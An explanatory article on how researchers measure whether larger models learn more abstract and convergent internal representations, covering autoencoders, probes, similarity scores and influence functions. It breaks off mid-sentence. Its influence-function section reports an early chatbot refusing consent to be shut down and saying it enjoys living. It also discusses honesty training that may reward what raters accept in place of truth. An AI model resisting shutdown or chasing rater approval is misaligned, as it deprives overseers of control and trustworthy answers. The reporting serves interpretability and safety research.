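# Do larger AI models form more abstract, shared and convergent representations, and would trained objectives attach to them?

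## Representations, features and scale

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its designers choose the steps but not the numbers that control them, which are called parameters. An automatic training process adjusts the parameters over a great many examples until the outputs are good. A large language model is a neural network that continues text, usually with billions of parameters.

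Nobody decides in advance how a network will encode the Golden Gate Bridge or the idea of a lie, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out. Some report that larger networks encode things more by meaning and less by wording, use one encoding for several languages, and encode things more like other, separately trained networks do. This matters for AI safety because training a model to be honest or to refuse dangerous requests builds on whatever concepts the model already has. If larger models had better concepts, and had the same ones, perhaps safety training would attach to the right concept more often. That is far from obvious, and stating it precisely requires some vocabulary.

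### From text to vectors

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe this starting vector, the embedding, as a context-free first guess at the token, good enough for simple predictions such as "pie" after "apple". The vector then passes through a stack of units called transformer blocks. In each block an attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, a layer of many simple units or "neurons", processes the token's vector on its own. Both add their results to the vector:

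$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the token's vector on entering block $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what attention adds and $m_\ell$ is what the perceptron adds. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. For example, the token "bank" on its own might suggest a financial institution, but if "water", "mud" and "fish" came earlier in the text, the attention layers add information that moves its vector towards "riverbank". After the last block, the network converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Many image networks work in much the same way, with small patches of the picture in place of tokens.

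A representation is a vector of activations, the internal values a network computes for an input. A model with forty blocks computes about four hundred of these vectors for a ten-token sentence, one per token per block, so "the model's representation of this sentence" means little without a specified layer and token.

### Features as directions

A vector of 4,000 numbers represents a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space, or a learned unit, that responds to one recognisable property of the input. If $d$ is a direction of length one, the feature's strength in a representation $x$ is the projection $x \cdot d$, which measures how far the point lies along the direction. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats the classic example that subtracting the vector for "women" from the vector for "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from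 "king". The shared difference is a direction for gender. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks generally encode concepts as directions like this one.

Beckmann and Queloz point out that a feature's strength can mean different things. For loudness or weight, it may track degree. A text cannot partly mention the Matterhorn, so for that feature strength is closer to how strongly the context evokes the mountain.

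Individual neurons mostly don't correspond to single concepts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of a model by the AI company Anthropic, describes neurons as typically polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron does several seemingly unrelated jobs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. The features interfere with each other, since activating one slightly activates others. Networks can tolerate this because any given text involves few of the possible features; a paragraph on the Eiffel Tower, for example, rarely involves quantum physics.

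This is less settled than it sounds. Lindsey and colleagues call their notion of a feature fuzzy, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. A claim that a model has more abstract features therefore depends on how researchers define a feature and which tool they use to find it.

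### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The standard worked case is Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, took apart at its middle layer. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes the strength of each feature $i$:

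$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder rebuilds the original vector as a constant plus a weighted sum of feature directions, $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalizes using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Templeton and colleagues built dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

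The autoencoder finds directions but does not label them. A researcher or another language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a label, which is a guess that can be tested. The dictionary itself is also open to question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists known failures that include duplicate features, features that split into several, and features that change when the autoencoder starts from a different random seed. The figure of 34 million is the size of the dictionary, not the number of concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, because a larger dictionary picks up rarer concepts in the same model.

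A probe instead starts from a concept that the researcher already has in mind. It is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from a representation. The researcher collects labelled inputs (French or not French, say), records the activations $x$, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ gives the probability of the label, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. One answer he describes is to scramble the labels and train the probe again. If it then scores 85, most of its original success came from its own capacity to memorise, and its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is only 2.8 points.

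Even a selective probe shows only that a network encodes a property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that networks can encode a property they do not need for their task. Testing whether a network uses the property calls for causal intervention.

Researchers usually intervene by adding a steering vector, a direction $d$, to a model's activations to change its behaviour: $x' = x + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. To find $d$, they commonly take the model's average activations on prompts that express a concept and subtract its average activations on prompts that do not. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls this method the difference in means. A single pair of prompts can be enough. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes an early example, a "Love" minus "Hate" vector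 that shifted the sentiment of a model's text.

Autoencoder features can also be used to steer a model. When Templeton and colleagues fixed a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature's direction can drive behaviour, but weaker evidence about what it does at ordinary strength, because ordinary text never activates it nearly that strongly.

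### Pretraining and fine-tuning

In pretraining, the stage of training that uses most of the data, a language model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and training adjusts its parameters slightly in response to each error. Features arise as a by-product. Training will tend to teach the model to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so improves its predictions. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the model will never learn a distinction that doesn't help it predict.

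Fine-tuning continues training the same parameters on a much smaller, more selective dataset. Developers may supply examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they collect human ratings, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Safety training, which teaches models to refuse requests such as those for help with weapons, is mostly fine-tuning.

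Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns features for many separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning combines them into a general feature for harmful requests. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found features for particular harms, such as backdoors in software, that activated mostly on the kind of text found in pretraining. These fed into features that activated on harmful requests of many kinds, typically in conversations between a user and the assistant. The researchers also trained feature dictionaries on pretraining data alone, and those contained very few refusal features.

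A trained objective here is a goal or behaviour that trainers try to instil. It attaches to a concept if the behaviour tracks that concept in situations the training examples did not cover.

### Three meanings of scale

"Larger" can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or measured capability, meaning scores on tests. These don't always increase together. A small network can be trained on more text than a big one, and two networks with the same number of parameters may score very differently because one's developers chose the data more carefully or trained it for longer. Here, "scale" alone means the number of parameters.

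Network size, training data and capability mostly rise together, since developers usually train bigger networks on more data and get more capable models. Commercial secrecy makes their effects harder to separate. Templeton and colleagues, for example, do not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. Lindsey and colleagues compare Claude 3.5 Haiku with a "smaller, less capable model", and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the result as shared circuitry that increases with scale. But the two models differ in both size and capability, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the increase.

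Open models allow better-controlled studies. Researchers can train networks of several sizes on the same data, or compare copies of one network saved at intervals during pretraining, so that only the amount of training varies. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a study of the second kind, in which probes on the saved copies showed that concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in pretraining.

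### What makes a feature abstract

Consider three possible features: a detector for the word "small", a detector for smallness in English, and a detector for smallness in any language.

| Input | The word "small" | Smallness in English | Smallness in any language |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a small house" | active | active | active |
| "a tiny house" | off | active | active |
| "une petite maison" | off | off | active |
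| "small talk" | active | off | off |

The word detector responds to letters, so it makes a mistake on "small talk". The other two respond to a meaning however it is worded, and the last does so in different languages too. An abstract feature responds to a meaning across many surface forms rather than to particular words or pixels. A language-independent feature is active for the same meaning in several languages.

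Researchers test how general a feature in a real model is by varying the input. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a Python function with the variable "right" misspelt as "rihgt". It was active on the same misspelling in C and Scheme, but not in English prose. It was also active on a division by zero and on an attempt to repeat a string minus one times, neither of which contains a typo. The researchers concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, though they did not claim that it covers every such error.

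A feature can be abstract in this sense without being broad. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to descriptions of the bridge, to mentions of it in several languages and to photographs of it, but it represents only that bridge. Another feature in the same model covers transit infrastructure in general, including trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. A model can get better at recognizing a concept however it is worded without its concepts becoming broader, and the reverse is also possible.

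### Four claims

Discussions of scale and representation tend to run together four claims:

1. Larger models hold more abstract features.
2. Larger models share more of their features across languages and media.
3. Separately trained models grow more alike in their representations as they get larger.
4. Trained objectives therefore attach to the concepts that the trainers intended.

Abstract features are not necessarily shared. A model could have separate, unconnected features for smallness in English, French and Chinese, each responding to the concept regardless of wording. Anthropic raises this possibility when it asks whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" might be running in parallel. Counting abstract features is also ambiguous, because if a larger model simply has more features of every kind, it has more abstract ones but not a higher proportion of them.

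Two models can each share features across languages and still organise concepts differently. One might use a single feature for "small", "petit" and 小 and place it close to youth and weakness, while another might also use a single feature for all three words but place it close to cheapness. Neither sharing within one model nor similar behaviour across models is therefore enough to establish the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks are converging on one common representation of reality. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) compares systems that behave alike to quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by different steps.

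The biggest gap is between convergence and the claim that trained objectives would attach to the shared representations. Suppose two models have identical features, and trainers fine-tune both to be honest by rewarding answers that human raters mark as true. Nearly every rewarded answer fits both the concept "true" and the concept "what a rater would accept as true". Both models have both concepts, and their similarity doesn't determine which one the training will strengthen. If it strengthens the wrong one, convergence may well lead both models to make the same mistake. Having more concepts might not help, because more of them would fit the examples, including abstract proxies that are more general than the concept the trainers had in mind. Having the right concept is also not enough. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for deception, warn that knowing about lies, being capable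 of lying and actually lying are different things.

The fourth claim could be true even if the others are false. For example, a small model's features might resemble no other model's, but trainers could still give it examples so varied that only one of its concepts, the intended one, fits them all.

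## How similarity between representations is measured, and how model size distorts it

Testing whether separately trained models grow more alike requires a measure of similarity, and there is no obvious one. One model may represent a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers and another as a vector of 4,096. Even if the lengths matched, there would be no reason for the seventh number in one vector to correspond to the seventh in the other, so subtracting one vector from the other would be meaningless.

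Researchers avoid this problem by comparing relations between items. They give both models the same $n$ items and work out which items each model represents similarly. If "violin" lies near "cello" and far from "tractor" in model A, they can check whether the same holds in model B, whatever coordinates B uses. The two models can take different kinds of input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) compared image models with language models using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The image model received the picture, the language model received the caption, and each pair counted as one item.

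The table $X$ holds the representations from one layer of model A, with one row per item and $d_x$ columns. $Y$ is the matching table for model B, with $d_y$ columns. The number of columns is the layer's width.

### What a score should ignore

Rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves every distance and angle between them unchanged. Multiplying them all by ten preserves the angles and the relative distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that neither operation should affect a similarity score.

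Some similarity measures, such as the older canonical correlation analysis, ignore every invertible linear map, including maps that stretch some directions and squash others. The reason is that the next layer of the network could undo such a map, so the network's behaviour need not change. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score of this kind stops distinguishing between networks once the width reaches the number of items. With 1,024 items in 4,096 dimensions, the vectors are generally linearly independent, and an invertible linear map can carry them onto any other set of 1,024 independent vectors. Two unrelated networks would then get the same score as two identical ones.

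### Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap

For each item $i$, list the $k$ items whose representations lie closest to it in model A, and call that list $N_X(i)$. Make the same list, $N_Y(i)$, for model B. The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score is the average share of the lists that the two models have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

If $k$ is 10 and the two lists for "violin" have four items in common, "violin" contributes 0.4.

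The score depends only on which items appear in each list, so it ignores rotation, scaling, distances and the order of items within a list. It can therefore miss large differences in overall arrangement. For example, the musical instruments could sit next to the furniture in one model and next to the weather terms in another. They would still get a perfect score as long as each instrument's ten nearest neighbours were the same instruments in both models.

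### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of items. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it for comparing neural networks. The calculation begins by subtracting from each column its average. The product $XX^\top$ is then an $n \times n$ table of inner products, in which entry $(i,j)$ is large when items $i$ and $j$ lie in the same direction from the average item. CKA treats this table and its counterpart $YY^\top$ as two long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

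$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The right-hand form gives the same number using the covariances between columns. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change under rotation or uniform scaling, but it does change when some directions are stretched more than others.

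A few directions can dominate the result. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, write CKA as a sum over the directions along which each model's representations vary most:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sum_{i,j} \hat\lambda_i^X \hat\lambda_j^Y \,(u_i^X \cdot u_j^Y)^2$$

Each $u_i$ gives the items' positions along direction $i$, and $\hat\lambda_i$ is the variance along that direction, rescaled so that the squares sum to one. CKA multiplies the two models' variances, so directions with high variance count for far more than the rest. Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2-base, an image model, with OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model, on 5,000 captioned photographs. Three directions held 27% of the variance in one model and 31% in the other, but they carried 80% of the weight in CKA. Including the remaining directions changed CKA by about 0.01. A high CKA can therefore mean that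 two models share a broad layout, such as animals on one side and vehicles on the other, without sharing much detail.

Researchers can also manipulate CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) describes earlier work in which researchers raised or lowered CKA at will without changing what the network did.

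### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings. It starts from a dissimilarity for each pair of items, usually one minus the cosine or the correlation of their vectors. With 1,024 items there are 523,776 pairs. RSA ranks the pairs from most to least similar in each model, then correlates the two rankings:

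$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}(D_X),\ \mathrm{rank}(D_Y)\big)$$

$D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the two lists of dissimilarities. Only their ranks matter, so the RSA score stays the same under any change that keeps the dissimilarities in the same order. Rotating a representation doesn't change the score if the dissimilarities are based on cosines, but it can if they are based on correlations, because a correlation depends on the average of each vector's coordinates, which changes with the choice of axes.

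RSA weights every pair of items equally, so it picks up differences in detail that CKA mostly misses. In the comparison of DINOv2-base with OpenLLaMA-3B, RSA was 0.75 when Koepke and colleagues kept only the top three directions, and it fell to 0.55 when they included the rest. But equal weighting also means that whether "violin" is further from "tractor" than "cello" is from "glacier" matters as much as whether "violin" is close to "cello". Only about 1% of an item's pairs are with its ten nearest neighbours, so two models could share nearly all their neighbours and still have a low RSA.

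### Which items are close, and how close

Neighbour overlap covers only nearby items and ignores distances, while CKA covers all items and depends on distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that when the two measures disagree, either difference could be the reason. They therefore built scores for the other two combinations, nearby items with distances and all items without them.

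To add distances to neighbour overlap, they give each shared neighbour a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X(i,j) - \log \tilde D_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right)$$

The distances $\tilde D$ are rescaled to be comparable between models, and $\tau$ sets the tolerance for differences between them. If items $i$ and $j$ are twice as far apart in one model as in the other, the weight is 0.5 at $\tau = 1$ and practically zero at $\tau = 0.01$. At $\tau = 0.01$, even a 1% difference in distance cuts the weight to about 0.37.

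You et al. use a score that covers the whole dataset but ignores distances. It is based on each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item to every other. A tree on 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the fraction of links that appear in both models' trees.

### Why wider models score higher by chance

Two models with unrelated representations should ideally have a similarity of zero, but their uncorrected CKA can be close to one. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the score expected by chance grows with $d/n$, the ratio of width $d$ to the number of items $n$.

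Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. When the models are wide and there are few items, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ therefore both have large entries on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and small entries elsewhere. The cosine between the two matrices is high because every item resembles itself in both models, as it would in any two models.

The size of the effect follows from the covariance form of CKA if we assume that the activations are independent Gaussian noise with variance one in every direction.

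1. The true covariance between any column of $X$ and any column of $Y$ is zero, but an estimate from $n$ items has an expected squared value of $1/(n-1)$. There are $d_x d_y$ such estimates, so their squares sum to about $d_x d_y/n$. This is the numerator.
2. The covariance table of $X$ with itself has $d_x$ ones on its diagonal. Sampling noise adds about $1/n$ to each of its $d_x^2$ squared entries. The total is about $d_x + d_x^2/n$, and the same holds for $Y$.
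3. With both widths equal to $d$, dividing gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d^2/n}{d + d^2/n} = \frac{d/n}{1+d/n}$$

Neighbour overlap behaves differently. Model A's list for an item contains $k$ of the $n-1$ other items. If model B is unrelated, each of the $k$ items on its list has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being on A's list too. The expected share in common is therefore $k/(n-1)$, and width doesn't come into it. For 1,024 items:

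| Width $d$ | $d/n$ | Chance CKA | Chance neighbour overlap, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.0098 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.0098 |

The CKA values match a formula for random matrices that Murphy and colleagues quote from earlier work. When both representations have width $d$, the formula reduces to $d/(d+n+1)$, which gives 0.333 at width 512 and 0.800 at width 4,096.

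RSA mostly avoids the problem. Gröger and colleagues group it with the width-dependent scores in their theoretical argument, but its chance level stayed near zero in their simulations. RSA uses only pairs of different items, so it excludes the diagonal, and the correlation between two unrelated lists averages zero.

The width effect also distorts comparisons between models that are truly similar. Suppose two models would have a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited items. Their expected score is then about $(0.25 + d/n)/(1 + d/n)$, which with 1,024 items is 0.50 at width 512 and 0.85 at width 4,096. A plot of CKA against model size would rise steeply even though the true similarity stayed the same.

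These figures are for an extreme case, because the simulated activations are spread evenly over every direction. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which lowers the chance level. The derivation still works if we replace $d$ with an effective number of dimensions, $r = (\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. This equals $d$ if all the variances are equal and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA-3B have widths of 768 and 3,200, so their chance CKA on 1,024 items would be 0.57 if their activations were evenly spread. But in Koepke and colleagues' data, three directions held 27% of the variance in DINOv2-base and 31% in OpenLLaMA-3B, so $r$ is at most about 41 and 31 respectively, and the chance level is below 0.04.

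So the width effect may be small for some layers and datasets, but it is not always small. Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 pictures to compare image models from the same family, which differed in width but not in training data or objective. CKA scores for randomly paired pictures rose with the models' combined width (correlation 0.88). Murphy and colleagues found a starker case when they compared two image-recognition networks with magnetic brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Such recordings have many measurements and few items. When the researchers scrambled which recording went with which picture, uncorrected CKA was equally high.

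Murphy and colleagues recommend debiased CKA, which removes the contribution of the diagonal. In their tests, it was zero for random and scrambled data. It was slightly above zero for correctly matched functional MRI brain scans, but not for the magnetic recordings.

### Why deeper models score higher by chance

Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model should correspond to which layer of another, so a common solution is to compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 12-layer image model and an 80-layer language model give 960 pairs of layers, and the highest of 960 scores produced by chance will be higher than a typical one.

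Gröger and colleagues put an upper limit on the inflation that comes from taking the highest score over many pairs of layers. Suppose chance scores vary around an average $\mu$ with spread $\sigma$, and the probability of exceeding $\mu + t$ is at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. With $M$ pairs of layers, the probability that at least one score exceeds $\mu + t$ is at most $M e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. This bound drops below 1 only when $t$ exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$, so the expected maximum can be roughly that far above $\mu$. The argument doesn't require the layers to be independent, and because neighbouring layers usually have similar representations, the inflation in practice is smaller than the bound.

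Taking the maximum over many pairs of layers inflates neighbour overlap only modestly. If the neighbour lists for different items varied independently, the chance score for one pair of layers would have a standard deviation of about 0.001 at $n = 1{,}024$ and $k = 10$. The bound then puts the expected maximum over 960 pairs at no more than about 0.014, compared with an expected score of 0.0098 for a single pair. For uncorrected CKA, the depth effect adds to the width effect, because each pair of layers already has a positive chance score and the maximum tends to come from the layers where that score is highest. In a simulation with pure noise and $d/n = 8$, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA rose steadily as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128.

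### Calibration by shuffling

Null calibration corrects a score by the value it takes when the pairing of items is shuffled. Gröger and colleagues' procedure, for a score whose maximum is 1, is as follows:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers with the items correctly paired, and record the highest, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the rows of model B, using the same shuffle for all of its layers, so that A's representation of "violin" might now be paired with B's representation of "tractor". Recompute every score and record the highest.
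3. Repeat the second step $K$ times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
4. Sort the $K$ shuffled results together with $T_{\text{obs}}$, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles this is the 191st of 201 values.
5. Report the calibrated score:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

A shuffle destroys only the match between the two models and leaves each model's representations unchanged, including their width and any uneven spread. The method requires no formula for the chance level, so it works for any score. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers.

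The calibration procedure has to include taking the maximum over all 960 pairs. If a researcher calibrated each pair separately at the 5% level and then picked the best, about 48 pairs would pass by chance even for unrelated models.

In the earlier example, the true CKA was 0.25 and the measured scores were 0.50 and 0.85. With the chance levels of 0.33 and 0.80 as thresholds, calibration gives $(0.50-0.33)/0.67$ and $(0.85-0.80)/0.20$, which both come to 0.25. The real threshold would be slightly higher than the average chance score, so the calibrated values would be slightly lower. Calibration barely changes neighbour overlap, because its chance level is so low. In image and language models, calibration removes most of the rise in CKA with capability but leaves the rise in neighbour overlap almost unchanged.

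Gröger and colleagues' guarantee depends on the items being interchangeable. If the dataset contains twenty frames from each of fifty videos, the shuffles have to preserve the grouping by video. A calibrated score above zero is also only evidence that some relationship exists. Two language models whose representations both depended heavily on text length would pass, since shuffling destroys that match too. And there is no outside standard for how similar two representations are, so a calibrated score of 0.25 does not mean that two models are a quarter of the way to being the same.

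### How fine the comparison is

Calibration does not correct for the choice of $n$ and $k$, which determines how much detail neighbour overlap can register. With 1,024 items and $k = 10$, an item's neighbours are the closest 1% of the dataset. If the dataset holds only a handful of cars, a photograph of a red sports car will have the other cars as neighbours in almost any competent model, because no other items are as similar. With a million items and the same $k$, the neighbours are the closest 0.001%. The photograph's neighbours might then be cars in the same pose in an image model, but cars of the same make in a language model that has only the captions.

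Koepke and colleagues measured this with DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA-3B. They looked for the neighbours of the same 1,024 image-caption pairs in larger and larger pools. At $k = 10$, the overlap fell from 0.135 with a pool of 1,024 to 0.008 with a pool of 15 million. That is still far above chance, but it means that two lists of ten neighbours share fewer than 0.1 items on average. When they set $k$ to 1% of the pool ($k = n/100$), the overlap stayed roughly level.

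The fall at fixed $k$ doesn't seem to come from a defect in the measure that makes every pair of models look different in larger pools. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool in the same way, pairs of image models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62.

The mix of items matters as well as their number. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, overlaps between different image models ranged from 0.48 to 0.68 when the pool held one photograph per category, and from 0.73 to 0.82 when it held twenty. With twenty, every model could fill its lists with other photographs from the same category, and the lists differed much less between models.

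## From matching words to matching meanings within one model

Similarity scores compare two networks, so they do not show whether a single network relies less on shared wording and more on shared meaning as it gets larger, which is the first of the four claims. The usual evidence for that claim comes from two 2023 studies. One traced a model's answers back to the training text that made them likely, and the other searched models for a direction that represents truth.

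### What an influence function estimates

An influence function is a formula that estimates, from a finished model, how one extra copy of a web page in the training data would have changed the probability of a particular answer. Retraining the model with the extra page would measure this directly, but pretraining a large model costs millions of dollars and there are millions of pages to try. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to image models with 300 million.

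Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $J(\theta)$ its average loss (prediction error) on the training data, and $L(z,\theta)$ its loss on one passage $z$. If the passage gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the best parameters shift so that

$$\nabla J(\theta) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at zero gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta) = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $J$. Now let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability of the chatbot's answer, given the prompt. The influence of $z$ on the answer is

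$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Training on $z$ moves the parameters along $-\nabla L$, and moving along $\nabla f$ makes the answer more likely, so the influence is large when these two directions align. The factor $H^{-1}$ shrinks movement in directions where the rest of the training data strongly constrains the parameters. Grosse and colleagues interpret an influence of 1 as multiplying the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7.

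For a model with 52 billion parameters, $H$ would have 52 billion rows and as many columns. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with an approximation called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's table from two much smaller ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full table would have 16 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones would have 17 million in total. EK-FAC then uses real gradients to correct the size of each direction. The researchers applied this method only to the perceptron layers and treated attention as fixed.

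The search is the other step that takes a lot of computation, because every candidate passage needs its own gradient. For most of their experiments, the researchers scored at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, a fraction of the pretraining data, and ranked them by influence on a given answer. A "top influential sequence" is a passage near the top of that ranking. The model did not necessarily copy anything from it, and the passage's effect is usually small. In the 52-billion-parameter model, influences above 0.1 were rare, and an influence of 0.1 raises an answer's probability by only about 10%.

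### The shutdown dialogue

Grosse and colleagues compared four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Many of the answers they studied came from an early Anthropic chatbot. In the best-known example, a user tells the chatbot that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to be shut down. The chatbot refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning.

At 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages all shared short strings with this dialogue but had little or nothing to do with its subject. One concerned Anglican bishops in the American colonies, where churches had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another was about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". At 52 billion parameters, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with its crew to stay. The next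 described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. These two passages shared few words with the dialogue, but they shared its theme of wanting to go on living.

Other queries gave a similar picture:

| Query | A top passage at 810 million | A top passage at 52 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot rejects a deal that trades safety for helpfulness | Complaint about parody containing "a race to the bottom" | Article on designing goals for AI agents |
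| Word problem about selling clips | Court document about elevator clips | Worked averages in a puzzle about friends |
| Joke answer that mentions the band Nickelback | Post about remixing a Nickelback song | Satire of Brexit |
| Binary search code with meaningless variable names | Text repeating A, B and C | Binary search in another programming language |
| "Inflation is often measured using" | Textbook passage on the Consumer Price Index | Study notes on the Consumer Price Index |

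The inflation row is the exception because, for simple facts, even the small model's top passages often contained the information needed. The contrast between model sizes therefore appears mainly when the answer involves a theme, a genre or a method.

The evidence comes mostly from reading examples. The researchers left out passages whose influence came from a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, and they say they don't know whether such passages reflect an error in the method or a real effect. For the clips and the code, they printed the second- and third-ranked passages for the 52-billion-parameter model instead of the first. However, paid readers who knew nothing about the experiment judged a majority of the top passages relevant to their queries.

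The most influential passages also varied by layer. When the researchers counted influence only through the middle third of the 52-billion-parameter model's layers, the top passages were related to the query more by theme. For the inflation query, the top passage discussed consumer confidence and trade deficits without naming the Consumer Price Index. Passages that repeated the index's name ranked higher when they counted influence only through the lower or upper third.

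### Other languages and reversed sentences

To test whether influence crosses languages, Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for each model on two queries, the shutdown dialogue and "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the same English passages. Their influence on the translated queries was negligible at 810 million parameters and rose steadily with model size.

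The water query is probably the cleaner test. The small model's top passages for the shutdown dialogue only matched its English wording, so they could not have helped with Korean. But two queries and two languages are limited evidence. The result also doesn't show whether the larger model uses the same internal circuits in every language or learns from English text in some other way.

A second test gave the opposite result. The researchers invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various training sentences would help a model complete it. Rewordings helped as long as the name came last. A sentence that began with Zorald Pfaff and ended with his office helped much less, and deleting the office from it made no difference. So the model had gained only some familiarity with the name from that sentence, and had not learned who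 held the office.

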